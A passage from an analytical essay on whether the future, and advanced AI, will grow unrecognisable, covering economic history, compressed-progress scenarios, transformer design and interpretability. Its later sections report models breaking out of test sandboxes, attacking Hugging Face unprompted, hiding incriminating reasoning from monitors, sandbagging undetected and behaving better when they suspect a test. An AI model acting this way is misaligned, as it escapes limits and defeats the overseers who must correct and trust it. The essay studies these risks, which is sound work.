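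His childhood points to a weakness in the household comparison, which mostly measures how inventions spread. Gordon himself dates electric light and a workable internal combustion engine to 1879. By 1940, 94% of American city homes had water and sewer pipes, and much of the later progress was the countryside catching up. The share of homes with electricity also can't rise once every home has it. Gordon's better argument is that few new items of similar importance have joined the list.

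Krugman's test of whether we could live in a 1940s apartment can also be reversed, to ask whether someone from the 1940s could manage today. Only the reversed test shows whether our world would still be recognisable to them. They could boil an egg but might struggle to book a train, apply for a job or pay for parking. Comparing households misses most of this change because it happened on screens. Gordon replies that all electronic entertainment, communication and computing made up only about 7% of American GDP in 2014, but spending is a poor guide to how much people depend on something, since households also spend little on tap water.

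Gordon prefers to ask what people would give up. According to The Technium, a blog by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, Gordon lets people either keep running water and indoor toilets but use nothing invented since 2002, or keep every recent invention but carry water in and waste out by hand. Most people would presumably keep the toilet. But this measures how much they need plumbing, not how fast technology was changing when they got it. Many would also give up electricity before cooked food, even though cooking spread extremely slowly.

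Nordhaus notes in a review of Gordon for The New York Review of Books that the gains from longer and healthier lives were larger between 1870 and 1970 than before or since, which strengthens Gordon's case. The case is weaker outside the United States, because many families in China and other fast-growing economies got their first refrigerators and washing machines after 1970.

So the claim holds up well for the physical side of American home life. That counts against Urban's assumption that each generation sees more change than the last, but it doesn't settle whether the next generation will.

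### A singularity that ended in 1918

The statistician Cosma Shalizi proposed in 2010 that the "Singularity" has already happened, as the Industrial Revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it was over by the end of 1918. His checklist of its features includes technology that grew too unpredictably for even geniuses to forecast, a disorienting change in how people lived and thought, the collapse of old limits on distance and time, and "vast, inhuman" systems for processing information, meaning markets and modern bureaucracies.

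DeLong agrees, and dates the break to 1776–1914. He argues that before 1800, economies worked much the same at the end of a century as at the start, so historians need to look at about 500 years to see economic change clearly. After that, economic change became the driving force of history. Most people had always farmed, herded, spun, dug or built by hand, but in the richest places few now do. DeLong thinks people may never again see such a profound change happen so quickly.

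Gordon's income figures follow the leading economy of the day, first Britain and then the United States. Income per head tripled between 1300 and 1800, or grew about 17% over a 70-year life. An American born in 1929 saw it double by the age of 28 and double again by 59. But most of that growth came after Shalizi's singularity had supposedly ended. Shalizi and DeLong describe when the old way of life broke down, whereas Gordon's figures show when most Americans got the benefits.

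The word "singularity" is used loosely here, since nothing in the nineteenth century became infinite and several items on Shalizi's list would be hard to measure. The historical point is still good. It fits Garfinkel's view of industry as a one-off escape from old limits better than it fits a curve that is still steepening. It also shows that a change can make the world unrecognisable to earlier generations without overwhelming the people who live through it, because they encounter the railway, the telephone and the car years apart.

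### A century in ten years

People would have less time to adjust if AI compressed the same amount of change into a few years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 taking place ten times as fast, starting in 1925:

| Event | Actual date | Date at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of nuclear fission | December 1938 | Mid-1926 |
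| First atomic bomb test | July 1945 | Early 1927 |
| Cuban Missile Crisis | October 1962 | Late 1928 |
| First Moon landing | July 1969 | Mid-1929 |

The missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

If technology advances *k* times as fast for *t* years, it brings as much change as *k* × *t* years would have at the old pace. Ten years at ten times the pace would bring a century of change. If all technology sped up twofold, which is METR's estimate for AI progress at Anthropic, a decade would bring only 20 years of change. If the pace keeps rising, each year's change has to be calculated separately and added up. A pace that starts at normal and doubles every year gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 years of change in five years.

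MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate how much research effort it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade, using Jones's equation for producing ideas. Researchers duplicate one another's work (λ = 0.75), so making progress ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times the effort. Ideas also keep getting harder to find (β = 2.4), so holding that pace requires effort to grow by 40% a year instead of today's 4%, a further 29-fold increase over ten years. The two increases multiply to roughly 600-fold over the decade, which means effort would nearly double every year.

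They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They still expect AI to exceed it easily, because in their cautious scenario research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They also try a harsher assumption, in which extra researchers soon have little to do except wait for one another's experiments. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They accept that under this assumption the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

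Their century of progress is also an average across fields. They point out that advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could add up to it even if medicine didn't advance at all. That might be a fair measure of intellectual progress, but a visitor to an ordinary home could fail to notice most of it.

### Five years that last five centuries

Kokotajlo expects AIs that think and act a hundred times as fast as people. To describe what living among them might feel like, he imagines someone in England who lives from 1520 to 2020 but experiences everything a hundred times more slowly than everyone else. To this person, the 500 years feel like five, and each month brings a little over eight years of events.

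If each century from 1520 is compressed into one year, England breaks with Rome in February of the first year and the Spanish Armada sails in September. Yet in December people still read by candlelight, travel by horse and write letters, just as they did in January. In the fourth year, which covers 1820 to 1920, railways appear in January, the telegraph in March, the telephone in July and aeroplanes in November, and the Great War begins in December.

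The speed-up is the same in both years, but the fourth year brings far more new technology. A forecast of "a century of change" therefore needs to specify which century it means. According to Gordon, the microwave oven was the only important new kitchen appliance between 1970 and 2016, so a hundred years at that rate would add about two.

Kokotajlo's analogy also speeds up too many things. His slowed-down observer sees a wheat harvest every three or four days. But wheat would still take as long to grow as it does now, so it would seem to take a century to AIs that think a hundred times as fast as people.

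### What stays at the old speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that people wouldn't think, talk or learn any faster, so they offer a second, more realistic version of their thought experiment, in which technology changes as it did from 1925 to 2025 but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. A real missile crisis might still last 13 days, since ships and negotiators would move at their usual speed, but there would be less time to learn between crises. Governments had 17 years between Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis to work out how to live with nuclear weapons. At ten times the pace, they would have had about 20 months.

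Many institutions run on fixed timetables. The American drug regulator held its meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because it must publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Governments can shorten a notice period, but not a childhood or a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a child in school from six to eighteen would live through the equivalent of 120 years of technological change at today's pace, with teachers who had trained before it began.

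The slow parts would also keep the world more familiar than the phrase "a century in a decade" suggests. Someone who lived through a century of technological change in ten years would be as bewildered by the new machines as someone who travelled from 1925 to 2025. But most of their friends would still be alive and only ten years older, and many would live in the same houses, whereas the time traveller would find almost everyone they knew dead.

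## Whether its makers would recognise an advanced AI after a few years

A technology can change quickly and still be recognisable to its makers, as long as they can learn about it as fast as it changes. The number of transistors on a chip has grown from a few thousand to tens of billions, and chip designers can still explain what each part is for. If AI and the methods for studying it both improved ten times as fast, AI's makers would understand it about as well as they do now.

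So step 5 of the argument also needs the premise that the makers' understanding of an AI will fall behind. They could fail to understand its design, its abilities or its reasons for acting, and the evidence on each is quite different.

### Seven years of transformers

The leading AI systems of 2019, 2023 and 2026 share a basic design. Each is a transformer, a type of neural network. A neural network consists of many simple calculating units, and training adjusts the connections between them. A transformer breaks text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, it can use information from earlier tokens to process each token. The table compares three OpenAI models, using Radford and colleagues' *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Information on Astra's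 design and training comes from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic design | Transformer | Transformer | Transformer, probably with some layers used more than once |
| First stage of training | Predicting the next token | Predicting the next token | Learning from large, varied datasets |
| Later training | None | Trial and reward, based on people's ratings of answers | Trial and reward, for reasoning before it answers and for using a computer |
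| Output | Text | Text | Text, and actions in ordinary software |
| Design details published | Size, number of layers, code | Almost none | Almost none |

Other developers have mostly kept the transformer too. Google's model card for *Gemma 4 31B* describes a related model that feeds images, sound and text into a single transformer. Nvidia has partly moved away from the design. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) presents hybrids of the transformer and Mamba, a design that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token.

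Even Astra's reported novelty, the looped transformer, rests on a basic idea that researchers published in 2018. A looped transformer passes data through the same layers several times. Raschka's example, a small model called Nanbeige4.2-3B, runs its 22 layers twice, so it has the depth of 44 layers but stores only 22. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that Astra uses this design, but Raschka considers it highly likely.

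The training has changed much more than the network. Microsoft AI (2026) explains that the first stage gives its model broad knowledge but doesn't determine how it should behave or handle long tasks. The model then learns to reason and respond through trial and reward. Raschka describes how developers train a model to use a computer. They give it a task and a screenshot, and the model chooses a click or a key press, gets a new screenshot, and continues until it succeeds or fails. When it succeeds, training makes the actions it took more likely. The developers choose the tasks and the scoring, but they don't write the method the model learns.

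Models are now also run in groups, with one agent supervising several others. An engineer from 2019 would recognise the network inside each agent, but would need some time to work out what the whole system was doing. That is a modest change for seven years, and little evidence that an AI's design will baffle its makers within a few years.

### If AI designed its successors

People led nearly all of that design work, so the record may be a poor guide to what happens if AI takes it over. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark argues that the field mostly advances when researchers enlarge a working system, see what breaks and fix it, and that new ideas on the scale of the transformer are rare. He thinks AI can't yet produce such ideas but may be able to automate its own development without them. If he is right, the first AI-designed models should look like larger, better-tuned versions of the ones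 people already build.

Clark is less confident about what comes later. As AI systems set more of the research agenda, they might substantially change how training works, and people might lack the intuitions to understand the new methods. He also worries about small errors building up. If a technique for keeping AI well behaved is 99.9% accurate in each generation, its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500.

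This calculation assumes that nobody corrects an error between generations. It also assumes many generations, and at four a year, 50 would take more than twelve years. The danger is greater if generations become much shorter, because there would be more of them and less time to find the errors in each.

An AI that designed its successor would still leave code, training data and records of experiments that people could read, but the quantity would make them difficult to check. At OpenAI's rate of agent use in October 2026, a researcher who wanted to check everything would have to spend all their time reviewing, and do it almost six times as fast as the agents worked. Makers could therefore lose track of a design even if they were capable of understanding it.

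### Predicting what a new model can do

Developers can predict some things about a new model very well. While GPT-4 was still in training, OpenAI forecast its final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It used the formula

loss = *a* × *C*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*

where *C* is the computing power used in training, *b* is negative, and *c* is the error that would remain however much computing power OpenAI used. The company estimated *a*, *b* and *c* from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the forecast was accurate. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth as much. Those forecasts were mostly good too, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

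The same technical report describes a case where extrapolation failed. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off. Models had been getting worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 got nearly every answer right.

Loss can fall smoothly while a useful ability seems to appear from nowhere. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it:

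| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring of this kind. Someone who measured the individual steps could predict the jump, much as someone who followed the range of early aeroplanes could have predicted when one would cross the Atlantic. But developers have to know in advance which steps to measure.

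AI models made several large jumps in 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and the ability to generalise, Astra scored 99.9%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. But Raschka notes that Astra was not far ahead of its rivals on an independent index of coding tasks. A general impression of how much better a new model is would not have predicted either result well.

Robotics is another case. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can control physical robots even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for, in an announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The robots solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. In a simulation with a two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Researchers seem to have had a similar experience with Astra, since a study cited in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*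 (2026) is titled "An Unexpected Robot Policy".

According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's models have also followed a higher trend line on the company's own index of general ability since the first Mythos model. Anyone who had extended the earlier line would have underestimated the later models.

A maker who can't predict an ability may still be able to measure it before release. OpenAI determined during development that Astra might reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which gave the company time to add safeguards. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. But OpenAI reached this conclusion soon after an incident in July 2026 in which several of its models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own, so it learned some of what its models would do from that incident.

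Someone also has to decide what test result would be alarming. Anthropic had teams of specialists use Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology projects, and no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz accepts that the model is only modestly better than the last one, but complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what score would have crossed its danger threshold. "The frog continues to boil," he writes, and he doubts that this method will catch a decisive change in advance.

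### What the written reasoning leaves out

Tests show what a model does, but not why. The easiest way to find out why is to read the reasoning that current models write before they answer. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, says this reasoning is readable because models learn to predict human language in the first stage of training. According to an expert quoted in Kahn's *Fortune* article on Astra's design (2026), reading such reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened in the Hugging Face attack.

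A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. It did in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1, so someone who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

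The reasoning of at least one newer model is harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Most of these results come from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra otherwise seems better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor.

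In an ordinary transformer, each token passes through the layers once. To reason at length, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Looping, which repeats the pass through the layers, lets the model take more steps before it writes anything. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports about Astra were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Kokotajlo worried that other companies would go further even if OpenAI didn't.

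OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the chain of calculations behind each token in Astra is at most about twice as long as in GPT-4. He agreed that monitoring is getting harder, but for reasons that don't depend on changes in design. Raschka suspects that better models need to write less, as a well-prepared student needs less scratch paper in an exam. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, writes 80% more than Sol to reach similar results, and few people worry that Sol is harder to understand because it writes less.

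Tests in which the models answered without writing out their reasoning give the critics some support. Astra could answer questions that required linking four or five facts, while Sol managed only two or three. This doesn't prove that looping caused the difference, but whichever explanation is right, more of the reasoning now happens in a form people can't read.

Companies also have a financial motive to continue. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The saving may be much smaller. Raschka describes a September 2026 study that carefully equalised the two designs' running costs and estimated a saving of 7% to 18% in training. Even a 7% saving is worth a lot of money to a company that trains its models on a hundred thousand chips.

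### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out why a model gives an answer by examining the activity inside its network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the usual school method of carrying the one.

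This was progress, because the researchers could identify a method that the model's own explanation got wrong. But they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said at the time that understanding what the technique revealed took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. An agent that works on a program for a day produces far more text than that.

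By 2026 Anthropic was using such methods to check new models. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that the company looks for internal activity associated with being in a test, even when the model writes nothing about it. Researchers then suppress that activity and see whether the model behaves differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 also reports signs that the model internally represented its occasional reckless or destructive actions as wrong while carrying them out, which makes simple misunderstanding a less likely explanation.

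These checks matter because behaviour alone is becoming harder to interpret. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used files or passwords from outside:

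| Model | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

But the newest models also wrote more often than any other recent Claude model that they might be in a test. The improvement could mean that Mythos 5.2 respects boundaries, or that it behaves well when a situation looks like a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

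Developers can now look for particular ideas inside a network, and sometimes find ones that the model's written reasoning omits. They are still far from fully explaining why a model acts as it does, and these searches find only what someone thought to look for. In this respect, makers already don't fully recognise their systems, even without an intelligence explosion.

### Improving machines that nobody can explain

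People have often built good tools without knowing why they worked. In 2019, Derex and colleagues showed how this can happen, using a wheel that rolled down a metre-long track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that people could slide in or out. Moving the weights inwards makes the wheel easier to spin, and placing them off-centre can give it a faster start.

The researchers arranged French university students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster and could see the previous student's last two designs and their results. Everyone then predicted which wheel in a pair would win. Between the first students in the chains and the fifth, the typical time for a run fell from about 29 seconds to 25, close to the best possible time of about 23. The average score on the ten prediction questions barely changed, from 4.6 to 4.5.

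In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Most of the theories were incomplete or irrelevant. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better but the other one worse, partly because they tried a narrower range of designs. A neat but partial explanation of an AI model could mislead its makers in the same way.

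The anthropologist Olivier Morin objects that poor understanding isn't the same as none. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, he points out that the students avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in every way. Their intuitions narrowed the search even though they couldn't explain the result.

Steam engines are a larger example, since engineers improved them for more than a century while nobody understood their basic physics. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, and Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Sadi Carnot published the first theory of what limits an engine's efficiency in 1824, and he based it on a mistaken idea of heat as a kind of fluid.

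AI researchers are in a similar position, but with more reason to worry. Watt lacked a theory of heat, but he knew what every valve and piston was for because someone had put it there for a purpose, whereas nobody chose the billions of numbers inside a trained network. A steam engine's owner could also judge it by the coal it burned and the water it lifted, because it did one job and ran the same way during an inspection. An advanced AI does many jobs, may behave differently when tested, and could help design its successor, which no engine did. Mine owners wasted coal because nobody understood thermodynamics, but if an AI's makers don't understand its reasons, they could be unable to tell whether it is working for them.

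### Vinge's wall and Newman's decades

Vinge (1993) thought that understanding would eventually fail completely. *The Coming Technological Singularity* describes science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine what would follow greater-than-human intelligence. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, which tests each change on living creatures, while people can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests much faster still would, he argues, create a future as different from the human past as people are from other animals.

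Vinge expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers who took it, who might think they were only adjusting a few settings. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not ended.

He also distinguishes a weakly superhuman mind, which is like a human one but faster, from a strongly superhuman mind, which is better in kind. Running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years, he suggests, might not produce a single human insight. The distinction matters for step 5 because, given enough time, an AI's makers could understand any piece of its work if it is merely fast, but not if its mind is as far beyond theirs as theirs are beyond a dog's.

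The analogy with dogs is suggestive but weak. People, unlike dogs, can write down half an idea for someone else to finish, and through cumulative culture they understand many things that no individual could work out or even remember. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 300 authors, so probably no one person understands every part of a leading model even now. People can also check solutions that they couldn't have found. There may be ideas that no group of people could ever grasp, but Vinge admits that he can argue only from analogy, and nothing shows that the models of 2026 have reached that point.

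In the Second Thoughts essay on an unrecognisable future, Steve Newman expects profound change within decades but not within a few years. He thinks AI will cross a threshold when it adapts to new work faster than people can. He compares this to the spread of a virus, which dies out if each case infects an average of 0.9 new people but can sweep through a population if each infects 1.1. Until now, people whose jobs disappeared could move to work that no machine did, but past that threshold AI might learn the new job first.

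He illustrates what could follow with a scenario on Ceres, a large asteroid. Ten thousand robots land in 2055 and double their number every year by building copies. After ten doublings there are ten million. Better technology then cuts the doubling time to six months, and by 2075 there are ten trillion robots and ten trillion digital minds doing research. Planning rules and worries about jobs don't slow them down, because nobody lives or works there.

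Newman expects the world to transform slowly because robots, materials and factories take a long time to develop, even with good AI. But an AI could become strange to its own makers without any of these advances, so his reasons don't show that AI systems will stay familiar for decades. He also allows that the new world might feel natural to people who live through the changes day by day.

### Following every step

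That last thought suggests a reply to Vinge. Makers who see every small change as it happens should always recognise the result, just as parents who see a child every day are never surprised by the child's face. But those parents may still have no idea what their teenager is thinking. Similarly, makers who watch each step can keep track of what an AI is, but will only sometimes know why it acts as it does.

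Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and two successors by November. Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference between the training summary published with Mythos 5.2 and the earlier ones. Yet over those two updates, the share of sandbox tasks in which the model broke out fell from 39% to 3.1%. Outsiders would not have learned why from the published summaries, though Anthropic's staff know far more about the training than the summaries contain.

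The reply also assumes that the makers have time to study each version. Suppose a company needs four months to study a model properly and can study one at a time. The first version takes a year to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before:

| Version | Month it is ready | Month the makers finish studying it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 16 | 4 months |
| 2 | 18 | 22 | 4 months |
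| 3 | 21 | 26 | 5 months |
| 4 | 22.5 | 30 | 7.5 months |
| 5 | 23.25 | 34 | 10.75 months |

When version 5 is ready, the makers understand only version 2. They could skip versions 3 and 4, but then they would have to understand three rounds of change at once, which the small steps were meant to avoid. More staff could study several versions at once, but each team would have to start without the findings about the previous version. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that recursive improvement could widen the gap between one released model and the next, so society would lose the chance to learn from the mistakes of models in between.

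The makers can avoid this backlog by studying version 2 before they start version 3, which keeps the delay from ever growing beyond four months. They therefore have some choice over whether AI advances faster than they can study it, although a company that waits may fall behind one that doesn't.

The makers of an advanced AI could also use AI to study it, which would speed up their understanding along with everything else. Anthropic set a good precedent in mathematics when it used Claude to shorten an enormous computer-checked proof, and a computer could check that the shorter proof was still correct. But no comparable check exists for an AI's explanation of why another AI acted as it did, and if the two AIs share a flaw, the explanation may leave it out.
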